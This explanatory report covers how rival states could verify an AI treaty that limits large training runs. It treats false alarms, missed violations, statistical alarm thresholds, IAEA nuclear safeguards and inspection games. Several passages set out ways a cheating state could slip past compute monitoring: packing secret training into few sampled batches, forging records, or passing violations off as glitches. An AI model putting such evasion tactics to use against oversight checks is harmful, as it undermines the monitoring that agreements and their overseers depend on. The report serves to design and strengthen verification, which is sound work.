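# Resolving suspected violations of AI agreements: false alarms, missed violations and step-by-step disclosure

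## What an AI agreement would check, and why an alarm is not proof

In arms control, verification means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. Researchers have started to work out how it might apply to artificial intelligence (AI), because rival states that agreed to limit the building of powerful AI systems would be unlikely to trust each other to comply. Any instruments they used would make mistakes, sometimes raising an alarm over a party that had done nothing wrong and sometimes missing actual cheating. Before switching the instruments on, the parties would have to agree on how many errors of each kind to accept, and after an alarm they would have to find out what caused it.

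Suppose two rival states, A and B, have signed a treaty whose only rule is that large training runs must be declared. Developers train an AI model by running data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference. Developers do both on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that models need, and they keep thousands of these chips in data centres. Much of the hardware can do either job, so when B's satellites find a data centre in A, B still knows little about what happens inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this gap "a large leap".

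Baker and colleagues use "large" to mean work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, but a real treaty would need a more precise threshold. They exclude smaller jobs partly because checking them would intrude on ordinary computing, and partly because methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

### Who checks whom, and with what

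The two sides are called the prover and the verifier, terms taken from computer security. The prover owns the hardware and has to show that it complies, and the verifier checks the prover's claims. Here A is the prover and B is the verifier, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that some agreements would have each state play both roles at once. Designers tend to assume the worst of both sides. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) imagines a prover made up of a government and all its companies, acting together to break the rules in secret, and an equally united verifier that wants to steal the prover's models and data.

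Checking starts from what A reports about itself. Baker and colleagues propose that the owners and users of large clusters declare both the chips they hold and the work they do on them. Computing work that A reports to B in this way is called a declared workload. Suppose A declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips and reports that all of them spent March on inference for paying customers. If A is lying, it might have trained a model and reported the job as inference, left a training job out of the report, or trained a model in a data centre that B doesn't know about. A sensible violator would choose the method B is least likely to detect, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check.

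Hidden data centres are a live worry. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but identified the facilities that house only 15% of the total. (It went looking only for large sites, so a determined search would do better.)

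Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do, network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors such as power meters could show whether the declared work matches the computing actually done. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These human sources are the most ready to use because they need no new technology, but their usefulness depends on how many people a violation requires and how well those people lie or keep quiet. The technical sources could give more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until research has advanced considerably.

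The technical sources are meant to give B little information, because A's models, code and customer data are worth stealing and A will not simply hand them over. In Cankaya's design, B gets only commitments, which are cryptographic fingerprints that fix the content of a record without revealing it, while A keeps the records. Later, B picks some of the records at random, and A must load the originals into a sealed computing environment. Software there checks them against the fingerprints, reruns the work and releases an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a similar scheme in which the test takes place in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. He adds that B may need to keep its tests secret as well, so that A cannot prepare for them.

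The check might output only a yes or a no. B could then receive an alarm with no account of what went wrong, and A may not know which test it failed. Even a fuller record would need interpreting. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data centre and the outside world, and calls the result "raw evidence", to be used later to check whether the declarations are correct.

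### The four outcomes of a test

An alarm is a test result that differs from what B would expect if A were complying. B's test can raise an alarm when A has complied and raise none when A has cheated, so there are four possible combinations of test result and conduct.

| | A kept to the treaty | A ran a secret training job |
|---|---|---|
| **The test raises an alarm** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct alarm |
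| **The test raises no alarm** | Correct silence | Missed violation (false negative) |

Correct silence, when A complies and no alarm is raised, is the usual outcome under a working treaty and part of what B signed up for. A correct alarm exposes A's secret training run, ideally while B can still respond. After a missed violation, A has its new model and B has held back for nothing. States are wary of such deals because they fear this one-sided restraint. A false alarm makes A spend time and money clearing its name, and perhaps reveal some secrets. It also uses up some of the goodwill between the two states that the treaty depends on.

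B can see which row of the table it is in, but not which column, which is what it wants to know. B could require a bigger discrepancy before the alarm sounds, which would mean fewer false alarms but more missed violations. Choosing that threshold is a separate statistical problem.

The number of checks makes the problem worse. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. If it runs one million checks a day and innocent faults trigger one alarm per million checks (an invented, optimistic rate), B will get an average of one false alarm a day, or 365 a year, even if A never cheats. If A cheats once that year and the system catches it, only one of B's 366 alarms will be real, so any given alarm is almost certainly false even though the system is very accurate.

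That arithmetic slightly understates what the verifier can infer from alarms. A training run that uses thousands of chips for months would probably disturb many checks, so a cluster of alarms from one hall of A's data centre should worry B far more than a lone mismatch. But faults can also produce clusters of alarms, because one bad software update can affect every machine that receives it.

### The attribution problem

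Suppose B samples a job that A's data centre ran on 14 March. The secure environment runs the job again, and the result does not match the fingerprint. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, the checking software may have misjudged an unusual but legitimate case, or A may have been training a model that night and forged the record. The failed check does not show which of these happened, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem.

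B could attribute every such mismatch to malfunction, but A would notice and could take advantage. Cankaya's design relies on the idea of a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a party holds back when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught, exceeds what it hopes to gain. If A can explain an anomaly as a glitch, it loses nothing by being caught, and even a very sensitive detector no longer deters it.

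B could instead treat every bug as a deliberate breach. At one false alarm a day, the treaty would not last the month. Cankaya expects false positives to make an agreement run this way collapse quickly, and cites the overconfident intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning about escalating on ambiguous technical signs.

A harder case is a real violation in which A's government had no part. A company might have run the job without the government's knowledge, or a customer might have hidden it from the company that rents out the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest reporting duties to help determine whether the government was involved. A host government is better placed than a foreign verifier to spot a violation on its own soil, so if it doesn't report one, B has some reason to think it complicit, though the government may have missed the violation too.

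Cankaya proposes a two-part answer to the general problem. Before deployment, the parties would test the system to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. They would also agree in advance on an investigation procedure in which each step discloses more than the last, and which "robustly terminates" in a verdict of technical error or malice. This procedure is a requirement for a future design, set out in a working draft that invites correction and lists as an open question what procedure would satisfy both sides. The requirement is demanding because some innocent alarms may never get a positive explanation, however much A discloses. For example, a stray particle can flip one bit and leave the chip undamaged, so inspectors would find no trace of the cause.

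### Suspicion, finding and enforcement

An alarm gives B grounds for suspicion. A finding is a formal conclusion, by a body with the authority to reach it, about whether a violation occurred. Enforcement is how the parties then respond, and the options Baker and colleagues list range from sanctions and export controls to cyber or military attack.

Suspicions, findings and penalties need separate rules because the consequences of a mistake differ so much between them. If the treaty required near certainty before B could question A, B would rarely ask, and A could cheat with little risk. But sanctions need stronger evidence than a question does, or a single data error could start a trade war. The bar for suspicion therefore has to be low, and suspicion should lead only to a closer look. A finding of violation needs a named body, a standard of evidence and a chance for A to answer. Penalties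 raise a separate policy question, because they usually also hurt the states that impose them, and states may reasonably disagree about how to respond even to an undisputed violation.

In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. For AI, the stages after verification are much less developed. Koopmanschap and Barten divide an agreement into its rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical checks, but study only the checks. Baker and colleagues sketch some options for which organisations should verify compliance and how enforcement should work, but otherwise leave these questions aside.

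These distinctions are not always clear in practice. Some proposed chips would both verify and enforce an agreement by refusing to run a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues advise caution with such devices, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A might also refuse to open its records, leaving B without the evidence for a finding about the training run itself. A treaty could make the refusal a violation in its own right, or establish a presumption that A has something to hide, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

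### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement with checks of this kind on AI development is known to be in force. The closest arrangement between the leading AI powers is a forum for talks. In late September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' statements use different names for the dialogue, but both broadly describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). An incident channel depends on a state reporting its own incidents, and verification exists for the cases where it won't. Still, such a channel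 might one day be a convenient place to ask about an alarm.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned no inspections. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would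 monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held its promised November session.

The political signals are mixed at best. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and days before the summit Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Outside checks have advanced further within the United States. Companies that signed a White House accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord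 on Thursday* (2026). But the accord is between the US government and American companies, and does not give a rival state anything to check.

Even two willing governments could not yet rely on the treaty between A and B. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

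## How the alarm threshold is set

Many checks on a data centre would produce a number rather than a yes or no. For example, when B reruns one of A's declared workloads, the new output may not match the recorded one exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. B can use the size of the difference as a test score. Honest workloads mostly get low scores and violations mostly get high ones, but some scores could come from either, so B has to decide in advance how high a score must be to raise an alarm.

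In an invented test, scores from honest workloads follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation (a measure of the curve's width) of 1. Scores from violations follow a bell curve of the same width, centred on 3. The curves overlap, so wherever the threshold is set, some honest workloads will score above it and some violations will score below it.

| Alarm threshold | Honest workloads that raise a false alarm | Violations detected | Violations missed |
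|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 2.33 | 1.0% | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 15.9% | 84.1% |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes about 94% of the false alarms, but B then misses half of the violations instead of a sixth. B can reduce both errors at once only by moving the curves apart or making them narrower, with a better instrument or more measurements. If B could average four independent scores from the same workload, the curves would be half as wide, and B would detect more than 99.9% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate, instead of 75%. To detect 90% of violations at that false-alarm rate, B needs the centres of the curves to be about 3.6 standard deviations apart.

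### Two rules for choosing a threshold

Under a rule the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed in 1933, A and B would first agree on the highest false-alarm rate they can tolerate, then choose the test that detects the most violations at that rate. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off. B calculates this ratio for each score by dividing how often violations produce the score by how often honest workloads do. In the invented example, violations produce a score of 2.33 about 12 times as often as honest workloads do, so a cut-off of 12 gives the 1% false-alarm rate in the table.

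In that example, the ratio rises steadily with the score, so the rule reduces to a single threshold. If A forged its records so carefully that their scores fell closer to 0 than those from honest chips ever do, the best test would instead raise an alarm for both very low and very high scores.

The Neyman-Pearson rule suits a treaty between rivals because nobody has to estimate how likely A is to cheat. B can measure the false-alarm rate before the treaty starts by running the test on workloads that comply with the treaty. The detection rate is harder to measure because it depends on the type of violation, and A will choose the type that B's test is least likely to detect. The rule also doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does.

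A second rule brings in those costs. B estimates the chance that a given workload is a violation, puts a cost on each kind of error, and picks the threshold with the lowest expected total cost. This again leads to a cut-off for the likelihood ratio:

cut-off = (chance of compliance × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (chance of violation × cost of a missed violation)

Suppose one workload in 2,000 is a violation, and missing it would do 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The cut-off is then about 2, which puts the threshold in the invented example at 1.73. B detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 4.2% of honest workloads. If a missed violation is only 100 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 2.50, and B detects 69% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. Over 10,000 workloads, this change in the estimated harm reduces the number of false alarms from roughly 420 to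 60.

A and B would probably have this disagreement, since a false alarm mostly harms A and a missed violation mostly harms B. The chance of violation is even harder to agree on. B would have to estimate how likely A is to cheat and put that estimate in a document that A must sign. The estimate would also change, because A's willingness to cheat depends partly on how likely the test is to catch it. A false-alarm rate is easier to write into a treaty, though the two sides would still need to consider the harm from each kind of error when choosing it.

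### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose B runs 10,000 checks a year, and five of the checked workloads are violations. The test detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest workloads. On average, B gets 4.5 correct alarms from the five violations and about 100 false ones from the 9,995 honest workloads, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct.

An alarm still raises the chance that a particular workload is a violation from one in 2,000 to about one in 23.

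To make its alarms more trustworthy, B should work on the false-alarm rate first. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase the share of real alarms only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping detection at 90% would increase that share to 31%, and cutting it to 0.01% would increase the share to 82%. B can't achieve this by moving the threshold alone, because that would also lower detection. It would need a better test, or a second test that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

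### Checking only a sample

Even a small random sample of A's workloads is likely to include part of a large violation. Suppose A's secret training run consists of 5,000 separate workloads, and B has a 0.1% chance of checking each of A's workloads. The chance that B checks none of the 5,000 is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%, so B has about a 99.3% chance of checking at least one.

Smaller violations are much safer for A. With 500 violating workloads the chance falls to 39%, and with 50 it falls to 5%. A therefore has a reason to pack its secret training into as few workloads as it can.

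The 99.3% figure depends on B drawing each workload independently and on A being unable to predict or influence the draw. If B instead samples whole batches, each with a 0.1% chance of being checked, and A packs all 5,000 workloads into five of them, B's chance of catching A is only 0.5%.

The figure also assumes that the test detects every violation in the sample. If the test independently misses one violation in ten, the chance of detection drops only slightly, to 98.9%, because B will probably examine several violations. But the misses may not be independent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that A has found a forgery that passes the test every time, the overall chance of detection is about 89%, and a bigger sample can never raise it above 90%.

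A similar calculation applies in arms control, where there are far fewer hidden items. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, proposes looking for nuclear warheads hidden among the 7,852 satellites of the Starlink constellation. Inspecting spacecraft would fire a beam of high-energy photons at each satellite, measure the neutrons that come back, and use a likelihood ratio to decide whether it carries a warhead. In simulations, 69 spacecraft flying alongside their targets could inspect the whole constellation in five years, with a 90% chance of detecting a single warhead. Inspecting a random tenth of the satellites would take only 17 spacecraft, but would have a 37% chance of catching a state that hid five warheads. Simple arithmetic gives roughly the same figure, since each warhead has a 9% chance of being found (a 10% chance of selection times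 a 90% chance of recognition), and five such chances combine to about 38%. Sampling a tenth works badly here because there are only five warheads to find, whereas the AI example has enough hidden items for a sample of a thousandth to work well.

The many checks that make a sample of AI workloads effective also produce false alarms. If A runs a million workloads a day, a 0.1% sample means 1,000 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 gives a false mismatch, B can expect about 36 false alarms a year, or one every ten days.

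Suppose A spreads its 5,000 violating workloads evenly over that year. B can expect its sample to include about five of them, so even a perfect detector gives it about five real alarms mixed in with the 36 false ones. B has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one real alarm, but it will catch A only if it can tell that alarm from the others. The yearly total won't help, because 41 alarms is well within the normal variation around 36. If A had run all 5,000 workloads on one day, B would have seen about five alarms on a day when it expected a tenth of one. Chance would produce a cluster like that about once in 13 million days. (A shared fault could still produce it much more often.)

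### Adding up evidence over time

B can check the same cluster of chips repeatedly rather than rely on a single check. The simplest method is to raise an alarm only after several high scores in a row. Suppose a test flags 1% of honest checks and 90% of violating ones. If one flag is enough, honest work triggers an alarm about once every 100 checks. If B waits for three flags in a row, honest work triggers one about once every million checks. However, B then needs an average of 3.7 checks to catch a continuing violation, instead of 1.1.

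Requiring three flags in a row causes a much longer delay when the test is weaker. If each check has only a 30% chance of flagging the violation, getting three flags in a row takes an average of 51 checks, or about a year at one check a week, compared with three or four checks for a single flag. The rule also ignores how far each score is above or below the threshold, so two very high scores followed by one just under it don't count towards an alarm.

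Sequential tests use every score. In the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, B multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive checks. B raises an alarm if the product rises above an upper limit, clears A if it falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps checking. The limits are calculated from the error rates the parties have chosen. For 1% false alarms and 90% detection, the upper limit is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, and the lower limit is 0.10 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.1.

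This saves time because B can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Suppose a subtle violation raises the average score by half a standard deviation. A test that fixes the number of checks in advance would need 53 to reach those error rates. By Wald's approximation, the SPRT needs an average of about 31 checks if A is cheating and 18 if it isn't, although an unlucky run can take more than 53 checks.

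The SPRT fits a treaty imperfectly because it assumes that A was either complying or cheating for the whole period. A might comply for a year and then start to cheat, and B doesn't want the good year to offset the bad month. In the cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which E. S. Page published in 1954, B keeps a running total. After each check, B adds the score, subtracts a small allowance for normal variation, and resets the total to zero if it is negative, so that A can't build up credit by complying. A small but persistent excess still raises the total until it crosses the alarm line.

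Suppose B sets the allowance at 0.25 and the alarm line at 8 for the same subtle violation. Honest work would then trigger a false alarm about once in 740 checks, and B would detect the violation after about 29 checks on average. A threshold of 3 on individual scores gives the same false-alarm rate but takes an average of 161 checks to detect the violation. With daily checks, B would wait about one month instead of more than five. Raising the alarm line to 10 would make false alarms almost three times rarer but lengthen the average wait to about 37 checks, so B still faces a trade-off, now between false alarms and late detection.

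B could shorten the wait by checking more often. Baker and colleagues estimate that making most verification methods several times faster raises their cost by roughly the same factor. They also see little value in saving hours if the diplomatic questions that follow take days. They list a cheaper option, which is to temporarily raise the sampling rate in the part of A's operations that looks suspicious.

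All of these methods are weakened by treating each check as independent evidence, because a badly calibrated sensor gives the same wrong reading every time. Three high scores in a row from that sensor count as only one piece of evidence, but a CUSUM adds up the repeated error just as it would a violation.

### How nuclear inspectors choose their numbers

Nuclear inspectors have had to choose such numbers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which looks for material diverted from civilian plants into weapons, starts by defining how large a violation must be to matter. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

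The IAEA must next choose how soon inspectors should detect a loss of that size. It bases this on conversion time, its estimate of how long a state with all the necessary equipment would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel 1 to 3 months, and low-enriched uranium 3 to 12 months. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA set standard detection goals of one month for material that is ready for weapons use, three months for the same kinds of material in used fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The goal for plutonium metal was therefore longer than its conversion time. The agency could relax the goals for states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

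Inspectors then test the plant's accounts. They take the material in stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a measurement of what is left:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

At a plant that handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the balance should be zero, and any other result needs explaining. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, the balance will almost never be exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The agency therefore combines these errors into a standard deviation for the whole balance, which it expects to be about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a separate waste store.

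Inspectors can now use the amount unaccounted for as a test score. They assume that nothing is missing and reject that assumption if the amount is too far from zero, typically by more than two or three standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result for a plant with nothing missing will fall outside those limits 4.6% of the time at two standard deviations and 0.3% at three. The agency follows the Neyman-Pearson approach by setting the false-alarm probability before it runs the test. The 2001 glossary says that the agency usually set it at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. Both editions say the aim is to limit the number of false leads that staff must investigate.

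Those choices can make even large thefts hard to detect at a big plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and draws up its accounts annually. If the 1% error applies to the whole 800 kg, the standard deviation is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. With a 1% false-alarm rate in a test for losses, the alarm would sound only when at least 18.6 kg appeared to be missing. If the operator stole 8 kg, the inspectors would have a 9% chance of detecting it from the accounts. For a 90% chance, the theft would have to be about 29 kg, enough for more than three bombs by the IAEA's measure. The IAEA acknowledges that this kind of test has a low probability of detection where measurements are poor or the quantities very large, and it supplements the accounts with seals, cameras and other monitoring.

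More frequent accounts would make some thefts easier to detect. If the imaginary plant did its accounts every month with the same 1% error, the monthly standard deviation would be about 0.7 kg, ignoring errors in measuring the stock left in the plant, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would be obvious. A thief could instead take 0.7 kg a month, which inspectors can look for by adding up the monthly results. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, the standard deviation for the year is 2.3 kg, and the chance of detecting the theft rises to 87%. But if one miscalibrated scale causes the same error every month, the errors don't cancel out, and the chance falls back to 9%. Repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, so the agency estimates the two separately and uses reference standards to measure the systematic part.

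A thief who leaves the books honest can hide only inside the measurement error. The alternative is to falsify the books so that the totals balance, and then hope that nobody measures the containers that are short. Against this the inspectors need a different test, in which they measure a random sample of containers themselves. The agency's formula for the number to check is the earlier sampling calculation run backwards:

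number to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the smallest number of containers the thief must empty to get a significant quantity. The IAEA commonly uses detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each, so that the thief must empty eight. The inspectors would have to check 28 containers for a 20% chance of finding an empty one, 83 for a 50% chance and 251 for a 90% chance. The formula assumes the inspectors will recognise an empty container when they measure it. If the thief removes only a little from each of many containers, the inspectors need more precise instruments, and the true chance of detection may be lower than planned.

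These two forms of theft have close parallels in a data centre. A could leave its secret training run out of its report and hope that uncertainty about how hard its chips were running hides the missing work. Or it could account for all the work with forged records and hope that B doesn't rerun them. B would use power meters to look for missing work and reruns to look for forgeries.

B could use power use to estimate the total work done at the 20,000-chip data centre that A declared. If that estimate had a standard deviation of 5% (another invented figure), this would equal the work of 1,000 chips. With a 1% false-alarm rate, B could be 90% sure of detecting a secret job only if the job used at least about 3,600 chips. B would usually miss a training run on 1,000 chips. The real figure depends on error rates that researchers have only begun to measure on AI hardware.

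Counting the chips is statistically easier because they are discrete items, so a correct count should leave none unaccounted for. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data-centre operators could submit itemised hardware lists, modelled on the inventories that nuclear plants give the IAEA. She rates the idea's feasibility as low for now because it would need a central body with the power to demand the lists. Even a complete list would show B only what A owns, not what the chips were doing.

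For AI, the parties would also have to agree on an equivalent of the 8 kg, because B cannot calculate a sample size or a detection probability from a limit as vague as thousands of chips for multiple months. They would then have to revise the number regularly, because better training methods can reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics. A threshold that catches every dangerous training run in the treaty's first year might miss some a few years later, even if the instruments work as designed.

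## How error rates change the incentive to cheat

A treaty would probably have to state the alarm threshold, so A would know it and would consider the test's error rates when deciding whether to cheat. A test that misses few violations may still fail to deter A if it raises alarms almost as often when A complies.

### The covert adversary

The covert adversary in Cankaya's design, who cheats only if the risk of getting caught is low enough, comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) studied protocols that let several parties compute a result from their private data without revealing it to each other. Earlier designers had assumed either that everyone would follow the protocol, at most snooping on what they received, or that some parties would cheat in any way they could. The first assumption is unrealistic when the parties are rivals, and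 protocols built on the second were mostly too slow to use. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary described behavior in much of business, politics and diplomacy.

A protocol for such parties must catch each attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor. In one of their protocols, the first party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation. The second party opens all but one, chosen at random, to check them, then uses the remaining copy. If the first party tampers with one copy, it succeeds only if the second party leaves that copy unopened. With ten copies, and a similar safeguard for the input data, the deterrence factor is about 90%.

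Cankaya applies the idea to data centres, where B's random checks serve the same purpose as opening the copies. Under the deterrence condition in Cankaya's draft, if A would lose 10 units of whatever it values by getting caught, and B would catch it 90% of the time, A should not cheat for a gain of less than 9 (90% of 10).

However, Aumann and Lindell also require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party. They call this crucial, because otherwise a party caught cheating could blame an anomaly in the protocol. In their example of weak evidence, a party breaks the rules by tossing a coin that lands on 1 twice as often as on 0. A single 1 doesn't prove cheating, because a fair coin lands on 1 half the time. Aumann and Lindell exclude protocols with this problem by definition, but a treaty on AI can't rule out false accusations that way because chips and checking software make mistakes.

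An honest party's computer might crash halfway through a protocol, which would look like cheating. To leave cheats with fewer excuses, Aumann and Lindell suggest that each party save its inputs and incoming messages to disk as it goes, so that it can restart from the same point. A crash that also destroyed the disk at a critical moment would then be highly suspicious. A treaty could similarly require A to keep backup copies of any record B might ask for, so that A could not easily claim to have lost one.

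### Adding false alarms to the calculation

Suppose that every alarm brings the same penalty, which costs A an amount L, whether or not A cheated. Let G be A's gain from cheating, p the chance of an alarm if it cheats, and α the chance of an alarm if it complies. If A complies, it expects to lose αL. If it cheats, it gains G and expects to lose pL. Complying is at least as good for A when −αL ≥ G − pL, which rearranges to:

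G ≤ (p − α) × L

If A gains more from cheating than it loses from the penalty, even a perfect test can't deter it. With an imperfect test, A risks punishment whether or not it cheats, so it compares the chance of an alarm if it cheats with the chance if it complies.

For a single check with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, the limit on G is 0.89L, barely lower than the 0.90L from Cankaya's condition. But B will make many checks, and one alarm might be enough to end the treaty. In the next table, A either complies throughout or cheats in just one of the workloads that B checks, and it incurs the penalty once if there is any alarm during the year.

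| Checks a year | Chance of an alarm if A complies | Chance of an alarm if A cheats once | Largest gain that B can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90% | 0.89L |
| 10 | 9.6% | 90.9% | 0.81L |
| 100 | 63.4% | 96.3% | 0.33L |
| 400 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 0.02L |

With 400 checks, A will almost certainly incur the penalty whether or not it cheats, so the penalty barely deters cheating. A separate penalty for each alarm would keep the limit at 0.89L, because one violation still raises the expected number of alarms by 0.89. But an honest A would then incur about four penalties a year, and would probably do better to leave the treaty.

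B can fix most of this by investigating alarms before it imposes any penalty. Suppose an investigation clears 99% of false alarms and confirms 95% of real ones. With 100 checks a year, an honest A then has a 1% chance of punishment and a cheating A has an 86% chance. The largest gain from cheating that B can deter rises from 0.33L to 0.85L, but it falls to 0.45L if A can pass off half of its real violations as glitches. The investigation therefore has to be good at both clearing false alarms and confirming real violations, and accepting excuses too readily would undo much of the benefit.

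The limit also depends on whether A keeps its gain after B catches it. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a bank robber, who has less to fear from being caught if the police let him keep the money. If A lost the whole gain on detection, a single check with the same error rates would deter gains of up to 8.9L, ten times as much. B could achieve this by stopping a secret training run before it produces a useful model. Taking away the gain afterwards would be much harder, since A can copy the finished weights and hide them.

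### Inspection games

B must also decide when to check, which A will try to guess. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher analysed how to spread a few arms control inspections over a longer period. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. A statistician usually takes the truth as given, but here A chooses whether to commit a violation.

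A small version of Dresher's game appears in von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*. Put in terms of the treaty, it lasts two months, B can afford one inspection, and A wants to cheat once. An inspection always catches a violation in the same month, and A can see whether B has used its inspection. B scores 1 for catching a violation, loses 1 for missing one, and scores 0 if A complies throughout. A's score is the opposite of B's. The players choose at the same time in the first month, with these results for B:

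| | A complies in month 1 | A cheats in month 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **B inspects in month 1** | −1 (A cheats safely in month 2) | 1 (B catches A) |
| **B waits** | 0 (B can inspect in month 2, so A complies) | −1 (A gets away with it) |

Each side does worse if the other can predict its choice. If B were sure to inspect in the first month, A would wait for the second, and if B were sure to wait, A would cheat at once. If A were sure to cheat in the first month, B would inspect then, and if A were sure to comply, B would save its inspection. The only stable solution is for both to choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. B inspects in the first month with probability 1/3. B's average score is then (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3 if A cheats that month and (1/3 × −1) + (2/3 × 0) = −1/3 if A complies, so A can't do better by changing its choice. A cheats in the first month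 with the same probability. Over the two months, A gets away with a violation four times in nine and is caught once in nine.

Some of A's success comes from counting inspections, since A can cheat safely once B has used its only one. Cankaya's design largely removes this advantage because A has to commit to its records before B chooses which ones to check, so A never knows that it can cheat safely.

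B may also gain by announcing its inspection plan. Announcing it makes no difference in the game above, because one side's loss is the other's gain. But as Michael Maschler argued in 1966, an inspector would usually prefer compliance to a caught violation, because a violation means that the treaty has failed to prevent cheating. Suppose B loses half a point when it catches A, instead of gaining one. In the new equilibrium, A cheats in the first month two-thirds of the time, and B's average score is −2/3. If B instead commits publicly to inspecting in the first month with probability 1/3, or slightly more, A has no reason to cheat while B still has its inspection. B's average score improves to −1/3, and A does about as well as before. A has to believe the announcement, so von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a roulette wheel or another device with verifiable odds.

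False alarms give B another reason to commit. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, note that when false alarms are unavoidable, an announced strategy may induce compliance where an unannounced one would not. The reason is fairly intuitive. If B were certain that A was complying, it would know that every alarm was false, and since false alarms cost B something too, it would be tempted to stop responding to them. A could foresee this and cheat. A binding promise to respond to alarms takes the temptation away. (In their model, a false alarm costs the inspected party less than a sanction would, and inspectors always resolve it correctly. AI inspectors can't yet count on the second part.)

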